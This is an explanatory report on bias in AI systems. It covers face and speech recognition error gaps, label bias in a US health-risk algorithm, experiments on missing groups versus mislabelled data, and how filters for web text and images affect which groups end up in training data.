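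False negatives depended heavily on photo quality. On mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and equipment, Black and white Americans had the lowest false negative rates. On poorer border photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists possible causes such as lighting that leaves dark skin underexposed, or a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short traveller. Better cameras would address the problem directly, though better training data might also help a program make fewer errors on bad photographs.

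False positives occur even with excellent photographs. NIST explains that an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another, so a shared threshold produces more false positives for that group, as in the X-ray example. NIST says this can happen when a group is under-represented in the training data. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a program trained on photographs that include only one Black person. The program would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person and would not learn to tell other Black people apart.

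Even a moderate difference in scores can produce a very large ratio between error rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow bell curves with the same spread in groups A and B, but the average is 0.8 standard deviations higher in group B. The table shows the effect on error rates at three thresholds, measured in standard deviations above group A's average.

| Threshold | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Difference (points) | Ratio |
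|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 9.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 1.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.07% | 0.07 | 22 |

The absolute gap is the difference between the two rates, and the relative gap is their ratio. Raising the threshold in this example makes false positives rarer in both groups and nearly eliminates the absolute gap, but it quadruples the relative gap. A company could therefore accurately report that the gap had almost disappeared while a critic accurately reported that it had grown.

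### How large the gaps are now

In its current tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about three in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a false positive. It compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test harder than comparing people at random.

The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results from March 2025. Among the ten best systems, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. The gap was much larger between narrower groups. The best system's rate was 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, at about one in 50 compared with about one in 15,000.

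A relative gap in error rates matters more when errors happen more often. If a phone wrongly unlocks once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, neither group has much to worry about. But a police search compares one face with a very large number of others, so false matches can add up. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches, and at 23 times that rate, about 230.

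Accuracy also falls when the photographs are worse. The best system for matching mugshots misses about one true match in 500, but it misses one in 30 when comparing a picture from a kiosk camera with a visa photograph. The federation therefore argues that a large relative gap in good conditions may signal a large absolute gap in bad ones. This is hard to check because there are few large collections of poor-quality photographs in which researchers know who everyone is.

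The 23-fold figure uses country of birth as a proxy for race, because NIST's visa and immigration photographs come with no record of race. For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues tried to make this proxy more reliable by using only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. But cameras and lighting also vary between countries, and the number of clerical errors may too. If an official files a person's photograph under somebody else's name, NIST will count a correct match as a false positive. The gap for Black Americans could also be larger or smaller, since they differ from West Africans in ancestry and in how officials photograph them.

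The 358-fold figure is even less reliable, because NIST has fewer photographs of such narrow groups and taking a ratio magnifies the random error in both rates.

Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Klare may know more than NIST about how customers use these systems, but the federation gives no data for the estimate, and his company has an interest in a low figure. The two figures may also describe different thresholds, photographs or kinds of error. For now, it is safer to say that the best systems have a gap in false positives than to give a single figure for its size.

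### The UK police database

Police in the UK search for suspects' faces in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make about 25,000 of these searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigator must check any match before anyone acts on it.

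The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of Cognitec's software with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold applied, the software ranked that photograph first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the database did not contain the volunteer, so any result above the threshold was a false positive.

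The next table shows the share of searches in this second set that returned at least one wrong person. The last column shows the share of searches in the first set that found the right person.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Right person found, all volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
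| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was over 100 times higher for Black volunteers than for white ones. The ratio is very uncertain because the standard error of the rate for white volunteers was as large as the rate, but the difference was statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio was only about four to one, but half the searches for Black volunteers who were not in the database returned a different person.

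Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. When the police set the threshold, they therefore have to weigh suspecting innocent people against leaving crimes unsolved.

A false positive puts someone whose photograph is in the database at risk. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture that the police submit, so the risk to each group depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated which groups would appear at the top of the list in false matches at a threshold of 0.70. If the police searched equally often for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of these false matches. If the searches followed arrest figures, Black women would make up 9% of the false matches, although they made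 up only 1% of the arrests. Asian men would make up 27% of the false matches, compared with 7% of the arrests. These calculations assume that the database is evenly mixed, which may not be true of the real one.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier laboratory review. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

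The drop from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing results must have been false matches. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.90 removed every false match and still found the right person in 92% of searches. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and blurred pictures from security cameras tend to get lower scores, so a high threshold could lose many more true matches in practice. To measure the loss, the police would have had to count how many of the missing results pointed to the right person.

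The public learned of the problem in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it earlier. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers.

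The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm, which showed no significant differences between groups at some settings. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the laboratory found no differences when it tested an algorithm from the company Idemia. In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether police outside the pilot were still using the old software, and whether police would have to keep the new algorithm at the settings where it had performed equally.

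In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the police had switched software. That month the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that police were still using the old software when the inspectors examined it. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to the inspectorate's figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

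The inspectors also found that some investigators didn't know they had to treat a match as a lead rather than as evidence, and that some acted on matches without enough further checks. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human checks protect people from the software's bias.

### Speech recognition

The best-known audit of speech recognition is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They then calculated each system's word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person spoke.

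The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was higher for men than for women in both groups, and highest for Black men, at 41%. Face recognition usually has higher error rates for women, so the group with the most errors may differ between face and speech recognition.

Koenecke and colleagues then compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. This suggests that the problem lay in the part of each system that interprets sounds. The researchers, who had no access to the training data, suggested that the companies had used too little speech from Black Americans. Different projects had recorded the white speakers in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so accents and recording conditions may have contributed to the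 gap.

The companies have updated their systems since these 2019 tests, so the figures do not show how large the gap is today. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and other colleagues tested a newer system, OpenAI's Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak or understand language. Whisper invented phrases when transcribing 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. It did this more often when a recording contained long pauses. Adding more speakers with aphasia to the training data might help, but so might better handling of silence.

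### Did unrepresentative data cause the gaps?

The strongest audit evidence that training data matters comes from comparing algorithms developed in different parts of the world. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms were better at recognising white faces and East Asian algorithms were better at recognising East Asian faces. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces while most others had high ones, so East Asian faces cannot simply be harder to tell apart.

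The most likely explanation is that developers in China trained their algorithms on more East Asian faces. But their staff probably also included more East Asian people, who might have noticed failures on faces like their own, as standpoint theory predicts. The companies may also have tested their products on East Asian customers and adjusted them until they worked. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the team, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what was in the data.

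Training data is a less convincing explanation for the gap in accuracy between men and women. Grother and colleagues found more false positives for women across algorithms and datasets, and training on equal numbers of men and women has often failed to close the gap.

The federation looked at eight companies that had each sent NIST at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the relative gaps in false positives by region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, and the other companies had mixed results. The different trends on the same test suggest that developers' choices affect the gaps, but NIST's results do not show whether the companies that reduced their gaps changed their data, their training method or something else.

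Even an algorithm with equal error rates can harm one group more if a company uses it mainly on that group. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, mostly in neighbourhoods where few residents were white. Better training data would not have changed where it put its cameras. Rite Aid also filled its database with poor photographs and did not train its staff properly. Employees followed and expelled innocent customers and searched others, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission later found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

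## Studies that separate biased labels from missing groups

Auditors of face recognition can check a system's answers against who is in each photograph. A hospital trying to identify the patients who need the most care has no such list of right answers, so it has to use records that stand in for need. Those records can misstate one group's need even when every group appears in the right proportion.

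### Equal illness, unequal cost

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients from each of two equally ill groups, A and B. It wants to give extra nursing support to the 300 patients who need it most, and it trains a model to predict each patient's medical costs as a proxy for need. Patients from group B find it harder to get appointments, so the hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $1,400 on group B.

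| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | 100 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| 3 | 200 | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| 2 or fewer | 650 | $4,000 or less | $2,800 or less |

If the hospital ranked patients by illness, the 150 people in each group with four or five conditions would get places. If it ranked them by cost, using a model that predicts costs perfectly, group A would get 250 places and group B would get 50. A hundred patients from group B with four conditions would lose their places to patients from group A with three.

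The data is representative and balanced, and every recorded cost is correct. The label bias comes from the choice of what to record. More records from group B would only help the model predict that group's low costs more precisely.

The model can produce this result without data on anyone's group, as long as its inputs include a feature that differs between the groups, such as last year's bills. If its only input were the number of conditions, it would predict the average of $1,700 per condition for everybody, and the hospital would choose the same 300 patients as if it had ranked them by illness.

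### The health-risk algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm. American health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses and appointments, and industry estimates suggest they are applied to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, which outside auditors rarely see, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

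The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute.

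To measure how the gap in health affected who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the most widely quoted result, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

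In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features, again without race, and changed only the label each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
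| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme, without adding any Black patients to the data. It also directed the programme towards patients who cost less, which matters if the aim is partly to save money. A health system therefore has to decide what the programme is for before choosing a label. Even a count of chronic conditions may understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor, because the records include only diagnosed conditions.

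Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the system the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

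Later researchers have found possible label bias in other medical tools. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung-cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so the model may give them lower scores even if screening is just as good at finding their cancers.

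### Which part of a gap more data can reduce

Even when the labels are right, collecting more data reduces only part of a group gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features. Two people may have identical records but different outcomes.
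- Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that comes from the kind of model. If a developer could train the model on many different samples and take its typical prediction for each person, bias would measure how far those predictions are from the best possible ones. A straight line, for example, cannot fit a curved relationship however much data it has.
- Variance is the error that comes from having one particular sample. It measures how much the model's predictions vary from one training set to another.

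The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts. Suppose a model that predicts income has the following average squared errors:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bias | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Total error | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

More examples of the same kind reduce variance, so with enough data the gap would fall from 0.11 to 0.05. To reduce the remaining 0.05, the developer would need a more flexible model to lower the bias and more informative features to lower the noise. For yes-or-no predictions, the sum of bias, variance and noise has extra weights, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a prediction that differs from it is right.

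Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, a developer without further information can equalise the groups' errors only by accepting predictions that are worse than the best possible. Measuring something new about the worse-served group may be better than making the model worse for the other group.

The researchers tested these ideas on a census dataset of 32,561 people, using a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The researchers extrapolated that with unlimited data, this gap would be about four percentage points. More of the same data would probably not narrow the gap in false positive rates, which was already near its extrapolated limit of about eight points.

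Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Collecting more detailed job titles might therefore help the model recognise well-paid women in management.

In another experiment, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Of the five ethnic groups, the model's error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%. A group's share of the data was therefore a poor guide to how accurate the model was for that group.

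This method treats the recorded answers as correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in the labels. In the hospital example, a model that predicts costs perfectly has no noise, bias or variance in either group. The method therefore shows no gap between the groups, even though group B gets only a sixth of the places.

### Removing people compared with changing their labels

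In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared missing groups with biased labels by altering the training data in existing datasets. In some experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's examples. In others, they kept all the examples but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative, so that, for instance, high earners were recorded as low earners. They left the test data unchanged.

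They used five tabular datasets and two datasets of medical images. On the tabular data, they trained logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a probability, and two other standard kinds of model. On the images, they trained neural networks. They ran each experiment ten times and never gave the models the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, as an input.

The next table shows how many percentage points higher the false negative rate was for the disadvantaged group. The first six rows are results from logistic regression, and the last two are from neural networks. In the reoffending data, a positive label means the person did not reoffend.

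| What the model predicted (disadvantaged group) | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (women) | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income (unmarried people) | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, COMPAS data (Black defendants) | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low violent crime (communities not classed as white) | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
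| Employment (people who are not white) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk (people aged 25 or under) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on chest X-rays (women) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Tumours in skin images (people with dark skin) | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than three points. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two rows, women's income and women's X-rays, and narrowed it significantly for unmarried people. Changing a fifth of the labels had a larger effect in most rows. For women's income, changing labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. The small effect of removing people fits the earlier image experiments, in which a group's share often mattered little until the group had nearly disappeared.

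The comparison has limits. Removing 80% of a group and changing 20% of its labels are different kinds of damage, and nobody has shown that they are equally common in practice. Real label bias may be less regular than deliberate changes to one group's positive labels. The test data may also contain label bias, because Ceccon and colleagues call it "unbiased" only in the sense that they did not alter it.

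The researchers also asked whether adding a group helps when its labels are biased. With 20% of the positive labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when they left the disadvantaged group out. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and only the one for unmarried people was clearly larger. The experiment shows that adding people with biased labels can do harm, but it gives little reason to expect harm in general. Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to use their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

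### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

None of these models received the sensitive attribute, and neither did the health-risk algorithm. But Hooker pointed out that a model can often infer the attribute from the other features. Ceccon and colleagues measured how easy this was by training a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining data. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The second model's AUC was 0.998 for sex on the X-rays and 0.93 for sex in the income data, but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data.

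These scores help explain which group the changed labels harmed. The network could tell women from men on the X-rays, so it learned to treat them differently. After the researchers changed all of women's positive labels, the network detected 3% of women's disease, down from 44%, and 52% of men's, up from 46%.

In the COMPAS data, the model had more trouble telling the groups apart, so the false labels affected both. The share of non-reoffenders it correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 17 points to 15, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed how much worse the model had become for both groups.

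Removing the features that stand in for a protected attribute, as well as the attribute itself, can weaken the effect of label bias. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely related to sex from the income data, one at a time, changing women's labels widened the gap between women and men less and less. But the model may need information in such features. Age and address, for example, can reveal a person's group and help predict illness.

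*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) offers a more precise rule for deciding what to remove. As in the COMPAS dispute, courts want to predict crime but have records of arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same conduct, so if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences. They are therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. Using neighbourhood will make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

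The rule is to leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in the other features, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that following this rule improves predictions of crime when the feature has a straight-line effect on the model's prediction. But leaving out neighbourhood can make those predictions worse if neighbourhood strongly affects behaviour.

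Including a sensitive attribute such as race in a model can even help the disadvantaged group. Black men in the United States have higher rates of lung cancer than other men, and Coots and colleagues report that some researchers want screening models to use race so that the models find more high-risk minority patients. Opponents fear that this encourages doctors to treat race as a biological cause of disease. The dispute is about both accuracy and how using race affects medicine, so better data alone is unlikely to settle it.

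### Why label bias is hard to detect

The main difficulty with label bias is that it usually can't be detected from the data. In the first hospital, group B is just as ill but costs less because it gets less care. A second hospital, where group B costs less because its patients are healthier, could have identical cost records, so no calculation on those records can tell the two hospitals apart. Testing the model on new patients from the first hospital doesn't help either, because their costs understate need in the same way.

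A bad label can therefore pass standard checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure, and that the health-risk algorithm would have passed too. Obermeyer's team could detect the problem because it also had diagnoses and test results.

Ceccon and colleagues propose detecting label bias automatically by measuring whether a model separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group. Their measure rose on most of their datasets as they changed more labels, but hardly moved on the COMPAS data. A high value could also mean that the group's outcomes are harder to predict for other reasons. The researchers accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from real differences between groups.

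*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports more success with a tool called AEquity. The tool identified which of the three labels in Obermeyer's experiment would lead to the least bias, using records from 1,024 patients, balanced by race. But the researchers already had all three labels to compare. A hospital with only cost records could not have used the tool to choose a better label.

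A wrong guess about label bias can lead to the wrong remedy. In the hospital example, giving each group 150 places would correct the injustice, because the groups are equally ill. Coots and colleagues describe a case where equal shares would do harm. At the recommended risk threshold for lung-cancer screening, 74% of Black people in one large trial qualified, compared with 62% of white people and 35% of Asian people. Screening 62% of each group would exclude some Black people who would probably benefit and include some Asian people who would probably not. That conclusion depends on the risk estimates being right for every group, and label bias would make that doubtful.

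Evidence from outside the dataset can sometimes show whether its labels are biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movement to estimate how fast people drove, and found that police ticketed the same amount of speeding at different rates in different neighbourhoods. Such evidence is expensive and doesn't exist for many crimes. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers who have only a small amount of carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group use it to test their systems instead of training them.

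## Measurements of web data and of the language and image models trained on it

Developers train language models and image generators on billions of web pages and pictures, and they rarely know who made this material or whom it shows. A hospital, by contrast, can find out who its patients are and what its records measure. Web collections are too large to check by hand, so developers use automatic rules to select the data, and these rules affect which groups it represents.

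### How web text becomes training data

Most large text collections start from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly saves copies of much of the public web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a well-known example that its makers used to train the language model T5. They took one month's copy and kept pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be in English. They then dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. Their filters reduced 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text to 156 billion.

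The resulting dataset was far from representative of the world's English speakers. Servers in the United States hosted 51% of the pages. India has one of the largest English-speaking populations, but it hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. Many websites use servers in other countries, so these figures are only a rough guide to who wrote the pages.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later version of this process. The dataset's makers blocked 4.6 million web domains, extracted the main text from each remaining page, checked its language and deleted duplicates. They also left out Wikipedia and similar sources because they expected developers to add those separately.

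Developers also choose how much of each source to use, which affects whose writing a model is trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on a mixture of about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, so relying on Reddit links gave men more influence over which pages went into the data.

### Filters that remove dialects

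Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of obscene terms removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others. They sorted pages by dialect with a program that other researchers had developed from 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42% of the pages that the program classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those classed as white-aligned English. Only about 31% of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, law or politics.

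The 42% figure is uncertain because the program often misclassifies web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the dialect) to read texts that the program had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the program rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the blocklist may have removed many pages about rap music as well as pages in the dialect.

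Deas and colleagues used the same program to look for African American Language in 12 collections. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in 11 of them, and an even smaller share in the other, a collection of educational pages. They also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in mainstream white English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so a filter's effect on a dialect is hard to guess from its design.

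Adding text in the dialect would not necessarily represent its speakers better. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating it on social media. They also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but they agreed no more often than chance about which ones.

### Filters that score quality

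Developers also often score pages for "quality". OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to distinguish random web pages from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, and favoured pages that resembled the second group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers.

Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point. Together, all the school and area characteristics the researchers measured explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

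The filter's scores also had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. The topic of an English-language exam essay predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. The filter measured how closely a text resembled OpenAI's chosen examples. That is a reasonable aim if a developer wants that style of writing, but it is not a neutral measure of quality.

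In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites with pages describing their owners. Several gave low scores to pages from Asia. One filter for English text was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, and on others the filters mistook English text full of local names or products for a foreign language.

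But the filters did not always favour the powerful. They generally kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) called the value of quality filtering an open question and listed several large collections built without it. Another approach, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), is to ask an existing language model to score pages using a written definition of quality. The definition lets outsiders see what the developers wanted, but they would still have to test whether the model scores some groups' writing lower.

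### Filters for harmful text

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for harmful training text, including the C4 word list, and three guardrails, which are programs that block harmful inputs or outputs while a model is in use. The table shows how often four of these seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
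|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 47% | 61% | 49% | 77% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 19% | 30% | 22% | 38% |
| MD-Judge | 31% | 43% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 42% | 57% | 44% | 68% |

Every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one of the four training filters, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary text. The pattern also depends on the filter, since a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people.

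Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the ads objectified women, but to keep others so that sex workers would not disappear from the data.

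### Filters for images

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. Developers usually take the captions from alt text, which websites provide for people who cannot see the images. Much alt text is useless, so developers often filter it with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines how this filter affects CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures. The filter keeps the 30% with the highest scores.

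CLIP was trained on English captions, and the filter kept 48% of the pictures with English captions, a higher share than for any other common language. The filter was also less likely to keep pictures whose captions mentioned LGBTQ+ identities than pictures whose captions mentioned other identities. In a sample of 11,000 pictures with one face each, male faces outnumbered female faces by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards.

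Hong and colleagues labelled these faces with Amazon's software, which may make more mistakes on some groups than on others. A second method also showed that the filter kept women's pictures slightly less often than men's, and that it removed pictures of Asian people most often, followed by white, Latino and Black people. The filter therefore widened the imbalance between men and women but did not simply favour white people over everyone else.

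### Identifying a collection from one example

Different sources and filters leave traces that a neural network can detect. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. It correctly identified the collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 45.4% for 20 machine-learning researchers. When they instead divided one collection into three at random, the network did no better than chance on new pictures, so its success depended on real differences between the collections.

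These differences can be small. Suppose 30% of the pictures in one collection are cartoons, compared with 10% in another. If someone sees equal numbers from each, and guesses that every cartoon is from the first collection and everything else is from the second, they will be right 60% of the time. A network can combine many weak clues like this one.

Some of the clues are unrelated to what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections contain images of different sizes and resizing them for training leaves distinctive traces. They gave trained networks meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in one of the collections, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to that collection. When the researchers grouped real pictures by content, without using the collections' names, the groups matched the collections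 only 47% of the time.

The collections may differ in content despite that low figure, because a program that groups pictures by content might put all the dogs together even if one collection has far more dogs than another. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same content features, it identified the right collection 67% of the time. The features may contain traces of image size, so it is unclear how much of the difference lies in the content.

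In 2024, Youssef Mansour and Reinhard Heckel did a similar experiment with text, using collections that different teams had made from Common Crawl. They found that a network could identify which collection a single passage came from much better than people could. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all provided clues. Given text generated by a language model, the network could also often identify which collection the model had been trained on.

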